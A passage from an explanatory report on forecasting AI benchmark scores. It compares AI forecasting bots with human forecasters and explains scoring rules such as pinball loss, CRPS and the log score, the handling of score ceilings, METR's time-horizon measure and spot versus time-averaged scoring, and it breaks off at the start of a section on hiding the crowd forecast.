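The tournaments also show that a bigger group isn't always better. In spring, the top bot scored −4.51 alone, teams of two to ten bots scored about −2, and larger teams did worse. In summer, Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. Each added bot brings in some new information, but the bots added later are weaker forecasters, and an equal-weight mixture weights them the same as the best one.

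The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reports a similar result against superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. But the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time.

### Few tests on benchmark scores

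All of these tests cover general questions or simulated and historical data. Metaculus' tournaments include questions about AI, but the published results don't separate out forecasts of benchmark scores. Metaculus' *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI* lists the bots' biggest wins and losses, including a related question about whether a Metaculus bot would finish in the top 100 of a forecasting contest in early 2025. The professionals gave this a 0.7% chance and the bots gave it 81%. A Metaculus bot did finish in the top 100. The professionals had looked up the ranks of the Metaculus bots in the contest, which were 277th and 299th at the time. The bots answering the question had failed to find those ranks and were simply optimistic about AI. This example is not evidence that bots can state good quantiles for AI progress, because it was a yes-or-no question and Metaculus chose it for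 the large gap between the forecasts.

Stanford AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition* comes closer to benchmark forecasting. From September to November 2026, teams submitted programs that predicted whether an AI system had answered a benchmark question correctly. The organisers checked the predictions against answers they had never released. The systems had already taken the tests, so the programs didn't have to allow for new models, as a frontier forecast does.

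## How is a quantile forecast scored once the result is known?

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, found that some authors treat a high score as the best and others a low one. Pinball loss, the interval score and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) are penalties, so lower is better. Higher is better for the log score and the two scores that Metaculus builds from it.

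### Why honesty has to pay

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters can't expect a better score by stating anything other than their true beliefs. It is strictly proper if every other forecast has a worse expected score.

Metaculus explains the idea with a naive rule that isn't proper, in which the score is the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 25% chance that a benchmark score will be above 85. The table compares the naive rule with the log rule, which takes the natural logarithm of the same probability.

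| Stated chance of a score above 85 | Expected score, naive rule | Expected score, log rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.75 | minus infinity |
| 10% | 0.70 | −0.65 |
| 25% (the true belief) | 0.63 | −0.56 |
| 40% | 0.55 | −0.61 |

The forecaster does best under the naive rule by calling a benchmark score above 85 impossible, even if they believe it could happen. With the log rule, they do best by reporting the probability they actually believe, and they receive an infinite penalty if an outcome they called impossible occurs.

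Contest organisers have also adopted improper rules, sometimes for sensible reasons. FluSight, an American influenza-forecasting contest, used to give credit for probability placed near the actual outcome, because small misses made little practical difference. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, point out that this rule is improper. Suppose a forecaster thinks three neighbouring bands are equally likely, and the rule counts the probability on the correct band and on the band either side of it. Putting 100% on the middle band earns full marks whichever of the three occurs, while the honest forecast earns full marks only if the middle band occurs.

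FluSight also cut off log scores at −10 to avoid infinite penalties, which makes the log score improper too. A forecaster who gives an outcome less than a 0.0045% chance can lower it to zero without penalty and move that probability to outcomes where it could raise the score.

### Scoring the five percentiles

Pinball loss, which Zhang and colleagues used to fit their curves for compute, grades each quantile separately. If q is the stated quantile, τ its probability and y the outcome:

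loss = τ · (y − q), if y is at or above q

loss = (1 − τ) · (q − y), if y is below q

Take the invented forecast with percentiles of 62, 70, 78, 85 and 91, and suppose the best score turns out to be 88.

| Percentile | Stated score | Miss | Weight | Pinball loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 62 | 26 | 0.10 | 2.6 |
| 25th | 70 | 18 | 0.25 | 4.5 |
| 50th | 78 | 10 | 0.50 | 5.0 |
| 75th | 85 | 3 | 0.75 | 2.25 |
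| 90th | 91 | 3 | 0.10 | 0.3 |

The mean is 2.93. The outcome was three points above the forecast 75th percentile and three points below the forecast 90th. Outcomes are expected to fall below both percentiles more often than above them, so the penalty for the 75th was more than seven times as large.

These unequal weights make the rule proper. As with Zhang and colleagues' curves, the expected loss is lowest when the result has exactly the stated probability of falling below each quantile.

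The interval score grades two quantiles together. For an interval from l to u that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α:

interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) · (distance by which y falls outside the interval)

An 80% interval has an α of 0.2, so each point by which the outcome falls outside it adds 10 to the score. The invented forecast's interval runs from 62 to 91 and contains the outcome, 88, so its score is just its width, 29. If the outcome had been 95, the score would have been 29 + 10 × 4, or 69. A forecaster can avoid such penalties by stating a very wide interval, but the extra width then raises the score on every question.

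Bracher and colleagues describe a weighted interval score that combines several intervals with the median. With the weights they recommend, it equals twice the mean pinball loss, or 5.86 for an outcome of 88. The score can also be split into parts to see what went wrong. The widths of the 50% and 80% intervals contribute 2.66, the median's ten-point miss contributes 2.0, and the remaining 1.2 is a penalty for 88 lying above the 50% interval. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected American epidemic forecasts from many teams, planned to score 23 quantiles per forecast this way.

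CRPS grades the whole cumulative distribution function, F:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − S(x))² dx

S(x) is 0 below the outcome and 1 from the outcome upwards, which is the CDF of a forecaster who already knew the result. CRPS adds up the squared gap between S(x) and the forecast's CDF, and is measured in benchmark points. For a single-number forecast it equals the absolute error, so a forecast of 78 would score 10. The five percentiles, joined by straight lines from 0 to 100, score 6.4.

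Twice the mean pinball loss approximates CRPS, and 5.86 is fairly close for a score that uses only five unevenly spaced quantiles. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) explains that the weighted interval score converges to CRPS as the number of intervals grows.

### Near misses and direct hits

The log score for a continuous outcome is the logarithm of the forecast's probability density at that outcome:

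log score = ln f(y)

Joining the percentiles with straight lines gives the invented forecast a density of 2.5% per point at 88, so its log score is ln(0.025), or −3.7. If two forecasters' log scores differ by 0.69, the one with the higher score gave the outcome twice the density.

Comparing this forecast with a much more confident one shows how the rules differ. The confident forecast is a bell curve with the same median of 78 but an 80% interval from 75 to 81.

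| Score | Wide forecast, outcome 80 | Narrow forecast, outcome 80 | Wide forecast, outcome 88 | Narrow forecast, outcome 88 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% interval score (low is good) | 29 | 6 | 29 | 76 |
| CRPS (low is good) | 3.0 | 1.2 | 6.4 | 8.7 |
| Log score (high is good) | −3.3 | −2.1 | −3.7 | −10.9 |

The narrow forecast scores better under all three rules if the outcome is 80, and the wide one scores better if it is 88, but the margins differ greatly between rules. At 88, the narrow forecast's CRPS is only about a third higher than the wide one's, while its density is about 1,300 times lower. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* describes CRPS as sometimes quite lenient towards extreme misses.

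CRPS can also count only the part of the scale that matters to a decision. *Continuous Ranked Probability Score (CRPS)*, a tutorial for the `scores` software package, uses the example of a frost forecast where only temperatures below 4°C count. A laboratory that needs stricter security for models that score above 85 could count only the gap between the curves above 85. For an outcome of 88, the wide forecast would then score 1.9 and the narrow one 3.0.

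The log score is local, meaning it depends only on the forecast's density at the outcome. Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, notes that it is essentially the only smooth proper rule for continuous outcomes with this property, and argues that every evaluation should include it. Du mainly objects that CRPS is lowest when the outcome lands on the forecast's median, even if the forecaster thought that outcome almost impossible.

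This can easily happen with frontier scores. Suppose the record is around 60 and a forecaster gives equal chances to a score near 60, if an important model is late, and a score near 80, if it comes out in time. Each half is a narrow bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The CRPS is 5.1 if the outcome is 60 and 4.7 if it is 70, which the forecaster had practically ruled out. The log scores are −1.6 and −50.9. (The example ignores the rule that a record can't fall.)

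Bracher and colleagues give an example that favours the weighted interval score over the log score. Two forecasts of a count have means of 60 and 80, and the actual count is 190. The first forecast gets a slightly better log score because it is more spread out and gives 190 a little more probability. The second gets a better weighted interval score (87.8 against 103.9, where lower is better) because its quantiles are closer to 190. If the count were hospital beds, the second forecast would have been more useful, since its 95th percentile was 128 beds, compared with 118 for the first. Bracher and colleagues suggest that the choice of score should depend on the harm different errors would cause, and that the log score suits cases in which a single badly misguided forecast would be very harmful.

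When a forecast gives only five percentiles, its log score depends on the rule used to fill in the tails. If the outcome is 96, a straight line from 91 to 100 gives the invented forecast a log score of −4.5. An exponential tail gives −4.9, and a line that continues at the slope of the last segment gives minus infinity, because it reaches 100% cumulative probability at 95. Pinball loss uses only the five percentiles, so it is the safer choice when the forecaster supplied nothing else. When forecasters submit whole curves, the log score gives more information about how they handled the tails.

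### Baseline and Peer scores

Metaculus collects whole probability curves and scores them with the log score. When it revised its system in 2023, it considered switching to a rule that rewards near misses. In a survey, many users found it odd that the log score gave no credit for being close to the outcome, but many also found the alternative unintuitive for forecasts with two peaks. The results were fairly evenly split, and Metaculus kept the log score, which is a bit simpler.

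The site first rescales each question's range so that a flat forecast has a density of 1. It then adds a uniform density of 0.01 to every forecast, so that no outcome inside the range can produce an infinite penalty. A forecaster could offset this addition by submitting a slightly sharper curve, but would gain almost nothing. The site scores an outcome outside the range like a yes-or-no question.

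The Baseline score compares a forecast with the flat one. For a numeric question with closed ends, it works out as:

Baseline score = 50 · ln(density at the outcome / density of a flat forecast)

On a range from 0 to 100, the flat density is 1% per point. With an outcome of 88, the invented forecast's density is 2.5 times as high, which gives a Baseline score of +46, well above the November 2023 average of +13 for numeric questions. The narrow forecast scores −222, and would have scored −314 without the added density. If the outcome had been 80, the invented forecast would have scored +64 and the narrow one +124. The narrow forecast therefore scores 60 points more than the invented one if the outcome is 80, but 268 points less if it is 88.

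Baseline scores depend on the range the question writer chose. On a range from 60 to 100, a flat forecast has a density of 2.5% per point, so the forecast that scored +46 with an outcome of 88 would score 0. A forecaster may therefore have a high average Baseline score only because the questions had wide ranges.

The Peer score avoids this problem by comparing forecasters with each other. It is the average difference between a forecaster's log score and everyone else's on the same question, multiplied by 100 for yes-or-no questions and, in effect, by 50 for numeric ones. If the wide and narrow forecasters were the only two, an outcome of 88 would give the wide forecaster a Peer score of +268 and the narrow one −268. The scores on each question add up to zero, so a positive score means only that the forecaster beat the others who took part.

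Typical differences are much smaller. In Metaculus' spring 2026 bot tournament, the top ten bots averaged between 13.2 and 18.9, according to *FutureEval Spring Results*. On a numeric question, a Peer score of 15 means the forecast's density was about 35% higher than the geometric average of the other forecasters' densities. By default, both scores are averages over the time a question is open, but tournaments can instead score only the forecast standing at one moment.

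A proper score can still encourage exaggerated forecasts if prizes rise faster than scores. Metaculus adds up each participant's Peer scores in a tournament and divides the prize money in proportion to the square of the total, with nothing for negative totals. A guaranteed total of 10 has a square of 100. A gamble with equal chances of 0 and 19 has a lower expected total, 9.5, but a higher expected square, about 180. Metaculus considers the system essentially proper when a tournament has enough independent questions, because good and bad luck then largely cancel. That condition is hard to meet with a few questions about AI benchmarks, since one strong model can affect the results of all of them.

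When Metaculus ranked people by average score, the top places went to people who had answered fewer than five questions and been extremely lucky. If someone has answered fewer than 40 questions, the site now adds scores of zero to bring the total to 40 before averaging.

### The AI Digest leaderboard

The scoring rule for the AI Digest surveys is harder to establish. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey*, where people entered their forecasts, offers those who "score well" a possible place on a leaderboard but gives no formula. Neither the AI Futures Project's announcement nor Epoch AI's analysis of the results includes one. According to the AI Futures Project, Eli Lifland chose the scoring method and stayed anonymous on the leaderboard partly for that reason.

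Epoch AI reports that scores ranged from about −6 to 2. On the benchmark questions, they averaged −0.014 for respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 and +0.059 for the rest. Averages so close to zero suggest that the scoring rule compares each person with the other respondents, as a Peer score does, and the long negative tail would fit a log score. But other rules could produce the same pattern.

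The scoring rule had to deal with missing intervals. Respondents could add an 80% interval to their median, but on each of the five benchmarks fewer than 40% gave a valid one. To score everyone, an organiser must either ignore the intervals or assume a spread for people who didn't state one. Without the formula, we can't tell whether a high rank reflects accurate medians, well-judged intervals or both.

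### Six points near the ceiling

A forecaster who predicts 60% when the outcome is 66% misses by six points, as does one who predicts 92% when the outcome is 98%. On the logit scale, the first miss is 0.26 and the second is 1.45. The second is larger because fewer problems remain unsolved at 92% than at 60%. Going from 60% to 66% reduces the failure rate from 40% to 34%, while going from 92% to 98% reduces it by three quarters, from 8% to 2%.

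CRPS can therefore rank the same forecasters differently in percentage points and in logits. If two people forecast single values of 87% and 96% and the result is 92%, the 96% forecast is closer in points, with a miss of 4 against 5, but the 87% forecast is closer in logits, with a miss of 0.54 against 0.74. Rankings by pinball loss and the interval score can reverse in the same way, since those scores also measure distance.

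Converting forecasts from points to logits doesn't change the differences between their log scores, because it multiplies each density by a factor that depends only on the outcome. For an outcome of 88%, the factor is 100 × 0.88 × 0.12, or 10.56. Each log score therefore rises by ln(10.56), or 2.4, and the gap between the wide and narrow forecasts remains 7.2. Du shows that this holds for any smooth rescaling, and treats it as another reason to include the log score.

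The scale also affects how much each benchmark counts in an average. Suppose a forecaster's uncertainty always has a standard deviation of 0.6 logits. The 80% interval is about 37 points wide when the median is 50%, but only about 8 points wide when the median is 95%. CRPS in points will usually be several times larger on the first benchmark, so an average over both mostly measures skill at forecasting scores near 50%. An average in logits gives the two benchmarks about equal weight, although a score of exactly 100% has no finite logit.

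Points suit someone who wants to know what number will appear on a leaderboard, while logits suit someone who cares about how quickly failures are disappearing. The organiser should choose the scale before seeing the results, to avoid picking one on which a favoured forecaster wins. Bracher and colleagues describe a similar problem with lead times. Errors tend to be larger and more variable further ahead, so long-range forecasts can dominate an average, and it often helps to look at each lead time separately.

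### Coverage and width

Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated intervals, or at or below a stated quantile. (Metaculus uses the word for the share of a question's lifetime during which a user had a forecast in place.) Over many questions, 80% intervals should contain about 80% of the outcomes, with about 10% above and 10% below. If 80% of the outcomes fall inside a forecaster's intervals but all the rest fall above them, the forecaster has been underestimating progress.

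Coverage is easy to understand but also easy to manipulate. A forecaster could give an interval from 0 to 100 on four questions out of five, and an absurd one from 0 to 1 on the fifth. Coverage would probably be exactly 80%, but the forecasts would be worthless. The interval score would penalize them heavily, with 100 for each wide interval and several hundred for the absurd one.

Scoring rules and coverage can also reveal different faults. Du compares a forecast that is too wide with one that is too narrow by the same factor. For example, both forecasts might have the right centre but the wrong width by a factor of two, with outcomes that follow a bell curve.

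| Forecast | Coverage of 80% intervals | CRPS compared with a perfect forecast | Average log score compared with a perfect forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the correct width | 99% | 16% higher | 0.32 lower |
| Half the correct width | 48% | 8% higher | 0.81 lower |

The narrow forecast scores better on CRPS and the wide one scores better on the log score, although both rules are strictly proper. A proper rule guarantees only that the perfect forecast has the best expected score, so two such rules may rank imperfect forecasts differently. Someone who looked only at CRPS might not notice that the narrow forecaster's 80% intervals miss more than half the time, which is clear from their coverage.

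Zhang and colleagues report coverage error as well as average pinball loss, because a single average loss can hide where a curve is wrong and in which direction. Their S-curve had clearly lower coverage error than a model with a separate constant for each range of compute, but the two were almost tied on average pinball loss, at 0.00493 and 0.00500.

The coverage figures from the 2025 AI Digest survey are harder to interpret, because each describes many people's intervals for a single outcome. Of the 130 valid 80% intervals for Cybench, 70% contained the result, compared with 87% of the 146 for SWE-bench Verified. If the Cybench record had been ten points lower, many of the misses would have been hits, with no change in anyone's calibration. Epoch AI's table also omits interval widths, so the 87% could come from well-judged intervals or from very wide ones.

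## How are upper limits on scores handled?

Three different upper limits can apply to a forecast of a benchmark score. The mathematical maximum is the highest score the benchmark's scoring formula allows. The effective ceiling is the highest score a perfect system could get, given the errors in the benchmark. The top of the range is the highest score that the question's author lets people forecast in detail. On SWE-bench Verified, the mathematical maximum is 100% and the effective ceiling is probably between 90% and 95%, but a question's author could end the range at 80%.

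### Faulty problems

Epoch AI cites separate analyses that estimate that 5% to 10% of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, or 25 to 50 problems, are faulty. A system that solved every problem except the faulty ones would therefore score 90% to 95%.

Epoch AI's other figure, the 87% of problems that at least one model has solved, shows what models had managed so far. It isn't a ceiling, because a better system could solve those 435 problems and some of the remaining 65. If at most 50 problems are faulty, at least 15 of those 65 were sound but too hard for the models. The best score at the end of 2025, 80.9%, was well below all of these figures, so Epoch AI doubts that faulty problems were what limited it.

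The effective ceiling matters most for the upper quantiles. Ten people forecast this benchmark on Metaculus, and their combined forecast had a 75th percentile of 96.9. A perfect system could score that high only if no more than about 3% of the problems were faulty.

However, memorised answers could push a score above the effective ceiling. A test that rejects some correct solutions will still accept the official one, so a model trained on the official solution can pass where a better programmer would fail. A forecaster should therefore leave a little probability above the ceiling.

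### A maximum that is only an estimate

On RE-Bench, where a human expert's solution scores 1, the maximum of about 1.82 is the average of the estimated limits for the seven tasks, which range from 1.25 to 2.53. The survey respondents who forecast more than 1.82 may have disagreed with these limits, but after reading their explanations, Epoch AI suspects they never considered the limits.

Nobody knows exactly how fast a piece of code can run or how well a small model can be trained, so disagreeing about the ceiling would have been reasonable. Pimpale and colleagues put it at 1.67. Lifland and Jurkovic's distribution for it has a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.25, which implies a 76% chance that the ceiling is above 1.82.

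Even if 1.82 is the correct upper limit on the average score, a system can reach it only by hitting the limit on all seven tasks. A system that hit the limit on six tasks but only matched the human expert on the one with the highest limit would average 1.60. A forecaster who accepts the limits should therefore put very little probability just below 1.82. Because the limit could be too low, though, the question's range shouldn't end at 1.82 unless forecasters can also place probability above it.

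### Open and closed ends

Whoever writes a numeric question on Metaculus marks each end of its range as closed or open. The outcome can fall outside the range only at an open end. Metaculus therefore requires a forecast's CDF to be exactly 1 at a closed upper end and at most 0.999 at an open one. At the lower end, the CDF must be exactly 0 if the end is closed and at least 0.001 if it is open.

The CDF must rise by a minimum amount at each step, which accounts for 1% of the probability in total. On a question with a closed bottom and an open top, a forecaster can therefore put up to 99% above the range. The maximum rise of 0.2 per step applies only inside the range. If the range ends at 80, a forecaster can give a 90% chance to "above 80" but at most 20% to any single step below it.

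Metaculus' *Numerical question updates* announced ranges with open ends as a new feature. In its example, a question about supersonic transport, any date after 2030 would earn the same points and could count as "never". At first, users couldn't directly set the probability of an outcome beyond the range. The site calculated it from how much of their curve extended past the end.

The same update replaced the normal curve with a logistic one, which has fatter tails. Suppose a forecast is centred on 65 with a standard deviation of 5, and the range ends at 80. A normal curve puts 0.13% of the probability above the range, and a logistic curve puts 0.43% there.

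Metaculus expected open upper ends to be common for dates and less common for other numbers. A question about a benchmark percentage doesn't need an open upper end if its range runs to 100, but it does if the range stops at a lower score.

### An outcome of 88 on a range that ends at 80

Metaculus collects only the total probability a forecaster places beyond each open end of the range, not how that probability is distributed. If the outcome falls beyond an open end, Metaculus scores the forecast as if the question had been whether that would happen, so the log score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster placed beyond that end.

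Suppose the range ends at 80 and the best benchmark score turns out to be 88. A forecaster who put 15% above 80 gets ln 0.15, or −1.90. One who put 40% there gets ln 0.40, or −0.92, whether they expected a benchmark score near 88 or near 99. Everyone must leave at least 0.1% beyond an open end, so a forecaster's worst possible score is ln 0.001, or −6.9.

The rule is still proper, since forecasters can't expect to gain by misstating the chance of a score above 80. But good and bad forecasts get much closer scores. The wide and narrow forecasts compared earlier both had a median of 78. On a range up to 100, an outcome of 88 gave them log scores of −3.7 and −10.9, a gap of 7.2. If the range ends at 80, the wide forecast gives a 43% chance of a score above 80 and the narrow one 20%, so their log scores are −0.85 and −1.63. The gap shrinks to 0.8 and is the same for any outcome above 80.

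Authors have some reason to keep ranges short, because a shorter range allows sharper forecasts within it. The CDF always has 200 steps, so each step covers half a point on a range from 0 to 100 but only 0.2 points on a range from 60 to 100. For a frontier score, the author can safely raise the lower limit, because the score won't fall below the current record. Lowering the upper limit discards detail at the high scores where AI progress would surprise people.

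### When the top band is too wide

Prediction markets that divide the scale into bands can lose the same information. In Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?*, the bands were 2–5%, 5–10%, 10–20%, 20–30% and 30–100%. The lowest band started at 2%, which was the record before OpenAI announced that o3 had scored about 25%. At one point, traders gave the top band an 89% chance.

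The result was 40.7%, which fell in the top band, so that band's price of 89% earned an excellent log score of −0.12. But the price didn't show whether traders expected 31% or 99%. Someone who spread the top band's probability evenly across it would have estimated a median of 61%, about 20 points above the result.

One user asked for new bands, saying the interesting question was how far above 30% the score would go. Manifold opened a duplicate market with higher bands and planned to do the same whenever AI exceeded expectations. It had not started with 20 bands because that many would have used the market's liquidity (the money available for trading) inefficiently.

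Replacing the market improves later forecasts but can't recover the detail missing from earlier ones. An author could avoid the problem by choosing bands that need roughly equal gains in capability. Edges at 5, 12, 27, 50, 73, 88 and 95% divide the whole scale into eight bands. The six inner bands are each about one logit wide, so none is much easier to cross than another.

### Four shapes near the ceiling

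A forecaster whose median is close to 100% needs a distribution that stops there. Suppose the median is 90 and the 10th percentile is 80. A normal curve with those two percentiles puts 10% of its probability above 100. There are several ways to avoid this:

- A logit-normal distribution is a normal curve on the logit scale, converted back to percentages.
- A beta distribution covers only values from 0% to 100%.
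- A truncated normal is a normal curve cut off at 100, with the rest scaled up to make the total 100%.
- A normal with a lump moves everything above 100 to exactly 100.

All four can have a median of 90 and a 10th percentile of 80, but they give very different chances of a nearly perfect score:

| Distribution | Chance of a score above 95 | Chance of a score above 99 |
|---|---|---|
| Logit-normal | 12% | below 0.01% |
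| Beta | 17% | 0.5% |
| Truncated normal | 22% | 4% |
| Normal with a lump at 100 | 26% | 12% |

The logit-normal almost rules out 99%, which is risky on a benchmark with few errors, and it can't give any probability to exactly 100%. It also has an odd shape when the forecaster is very unsure. With a median of 50% and a standard deviation above about 1.4 logits, it has two peaks, one near each end of the scale.

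The beta distribution can misrepresent a forecast when the average is high and the spread is large. In the version that Cai and colleagues use, μ is the average and a lower φ means a wider spread. If (1 − μ)φ is below 1, the density rises without limit as the score approaches 100%. With an average of 95%, this happens when φ is below 20. A perfect score then becomes the most likely result under the forecast, even if the forecaster only meant to express more uncertainty.

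If the forecaster truncates the original normal curve at 100, the median drops from 90 to 89, so the forecaster has to refit the curve to bring the median back to 90. Even after refitting, the density at 100 is 63% of its peak. That is implausible for a benchmark whose last few problems are hard, because models usually take a long time to solve them.

A lump at the top makes sense when a perfect score is a real possibility, as it may be on a small benchmark. But the 10% in this example comes only from the part of the normal curve above the maximum score. The forecaster should instead set the size of the lump to their estimate of the probability of a perfect score.

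The number of problems should affect that decision. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) uses a beta-binomial distribution to model how often an AI system succeeds in repeated runs of one task. This is the distribution of the number of successes when the chance of success is itself drawn from a beta distribution. A forecaster can apply it to a whole benchmark by treating all the problems as equally hard. With the beta distribution from the table, the chance of a perfect score is 7% on a benchmark with 40 problems but only 0.03% on one with 500. These figures are rough because real problems differ in difficulty, but the beta-binomial gives a perfect score some probability without the forecaster having to add an arbitrary lump of probability there.

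If the effective ceiling is below 100%, each distribution can be compressed to fit under it. But a forecaster who is too sure of the ceiling can score very badly. A distribution that stops at 93% gets a log score of minus infinity if the result is 94%, unless the site adds a little probability everywhere, as Metaculus does. Forecasters can avoid this by mixing distributions with different ceilings. With 90% weight on a ceiling of 93% and 10% on the logit-normal that runs to 100%, the chance of a result above 93% is 2.7%.

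### METR's time horizon

Forecasters can also avoid a ceiling by forecasting a quantity that doesn't have one. The Epoch Capabilities Index has no ceiling, but its units have no everyday meaning. METR's time horizon also has no ceiling, and it is measured in human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines the 50% time horizon as the time humans typically need for tasks that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. It describes how difficult the tasks are, and the system itself usually works much faster.

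To estimate it, METR first needs a human time for every task. For most tasks, it pays skilled professionals to try them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the 228 tasks in the suite that Nguyen and Fithian analysed, there was no valid measurement and an expert supplied the time instead. METR then runs the AI system on the tasks and fits a logistic curve for its chance of success, p, on tasks that take a human t minutes:

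ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · log₂(t)

Here α reflects the system's ability, and β is how fast its success falls each time task length doubles. At a 50% chance of success the left side is 0, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. If α is 4.2 and β is 0.6, the 50% horizon is 2⁷, or 128 minutes, and the 80% horizon is about 26 minutes.

The formula has no upper limit because α can keep rising. But equal multiples of the horizon don't always represent equal progress. When Nguyen and Fithian fitted a flexible curve of difficulty against task length, the curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. So going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

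### The longest horizon the tasks can measure

METR can locate a model's 50% point reliably only if its suite contains tasks on both sides of it, which Understanding AI describes as bracketing the model between easy tasks it can solve and harder ones it can't. According to Planned Obsolescence, Cotra's blog, the suite's tasks ranged from one second to perhaps 20 hours. Once a model solves most of the longest tasks, METR has to extend the fitted curve beyond its data.

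The task length at which the curve falls to 50% is an unstable estimate because it depends heavily on the slope, β. Suppose a system succeeds on 70% of 16-hour tasks, and METR has no tasks longer than that. The curve falls to 50% at 29 hours if β is 1, at 43 hours if β is 0.6, and at 69 hours if β is 0.4. Success rates on shorter tasks give some information about β, but only if the same slope continues to longer tasks.

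METR (2026) enlarged the suite in January from 170 tasks to 228. The new suite has 31 tasks that take a human at least eight hours, up from 14, but only five of the 31 had measured human times. The extra tasks lowered the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

The improvement didn't last. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours and a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, with the upper end 5.5 times the estimate. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports that of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least once and four reliably. In a progress report for February, METR (2026) described even the enlarged suite as nearly saturated.

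Choices in the analysis also matter more near the limit. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% but changed earlier models' horizons less. The time horizon has no mathematical maximum, but in May METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, which made 16 hours a practical limit.

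Longer tasks raise that limit. METR's updated assessment from November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), uses a suite that includes much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish ones that take a person about a working week. The horizon has been doubling about every 3.6 months, but most of the human completion times in the new suite are estimates.

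Errors in the human completion times affect the level of the time horizon much more than its growth. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that no variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3, which is a little over four months of progress at one doubling every 3.6 months. A forecast of the growth rate is therefore easier to check than a forecast of the horizon on a given date.

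The measure may stop making sense for tasks that take weeks, before METR runs out of tasks. Cotra points out that people can usually split a month-long software project into pieces and work on them in parallel. An AI system that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might then be able to manage much larger projects, and its measured horizon could rise sharply. One of Cotra's colleagues at METR has suggested measuring tasks by the calendar time a large team would need instead.

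A question about the time horizon therefore needs no upper limit on the answer, a named version of the task suite, and a rule for resolving the question if METR publishes a figure but calls it unreliable. If the published interval runs from 5 to 66 hours, forecasts of 15 and 60 hours are both compatible with the evidence, but a scoring rule that uses only the central estimate will rank one far above the other.

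## What difference does the spot-scoring date make?

Forecasters can usually revise a forecast for as long as a question is open, so the organiser has to decide which versions to score. Spot scoring uses only the forecast standing at one set moment, while time-averaged scoring uses every version, weighted by how long it stood. The two methods can rank the same forecasters in opposite orders.

### Four dates for one question

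The Metaculus question on the best Humanity's Last Exam score before 2026 had four dates:

- 18 March 2025: the question opened, and people could start forecasting.
- 22 March 2025: Metaculus recorded the forecasts that count for the spot score.
- 31 December 2025: the question closed, and nobody could change a forecast after that.
- 1 January 2026: the scheduled resolution.

Lead time is the time between when a forecast is fixed and the date whose score it predicts. For the spot score, it was 284 days. A forecast entered on 30 December had a lead time of one day and did not count toward the spot score, however accurate it was.

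Closing and resolution can be much further apart. Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022) closed on 29 June 2025, two months before its scheduled resolution. The gap gives researchers time to publish their results after forecasting has ended, so forecasters can't use them. By contrast, Good Judgment Open will suspend its own Humanity's Last Exam question on 17 December 2026 and settle it the next day.

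The median Metaculus forecast for the 2025 question fell from 64.6% with 14 forecasters to 55.4% with 24 and 51.9% with 54. The middle half of the distribution ran from 50.6% to 75.1% with 14 forecasters and from 40.1% to 62.5% with 54. The best published score at the end of the year was 53.0% including developers' own reports and 38.3% excluding them, and the last median was the closest of the three to both. A spot score from 22 March does not reflect any of that improvement.

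Most of the 54 probably have no spot score. Metaculus normally reveals the crowd's forecast when spot scoring happens, so the median of the first 14 probably became visible only on 22 March or later. If so, at most 14 people had forecast in time to receive a spot score.

### Averaging over the life of a question

The time-averaged score on Metaculus is:

average score = 1/(t_close − t_open) · ∫ score(t) dt

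Here score(t) is the score that the forecast in effect at time t receives once the outcome is known. It is zero before the person's first forecast. An hour counts as 1/24 of a day.

Metaculus gives the example of a yes-or-no question that stays open for five days and resolves yes. A forecaster skips the first day, enters 40% on the second and 70% on the third, keeps it there on the fourth and enters 80% on the fifth. The daily Baseline scores, which compare a forecast with pure chance, are 0, −32, +49, +49 and +68, which average +27. A spot score taken on the second day would have been −32, and one taken on the fifth would have been +68.

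Suppose a question about a benchmark score stays open for 100 days, and the site hides the crowd's forecast for the first ten. Dana studies the benchmark, enters a forecast on the first day and never updates it. That forecast earns a Baseline score of +40. Emil does no research, but copies the crowd every day from day 11. From then on, the crowd's forecast earns +20 for 30 days, +50 for the next 30 and +110 for the last 30, when a new model has little time left to change the record.

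| Scoring method | Dana | Emil, copying from day 11 | Emil, copying only from day 71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spot score on day 10 | +40 | none | none |
| Time average | +40 | +54 | +33 |
| Spot score on day 100 | +40 | +110 | +110 |

Dana, the only forecaster who knew anything about the benchmark, wins clearly only if the spot score is taken early. The time average penalizes Emil for starting on day 71, because the first 70 days count as zeros, but it doesn't penalize copying that starts early and continues.

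### Hiding the crowd

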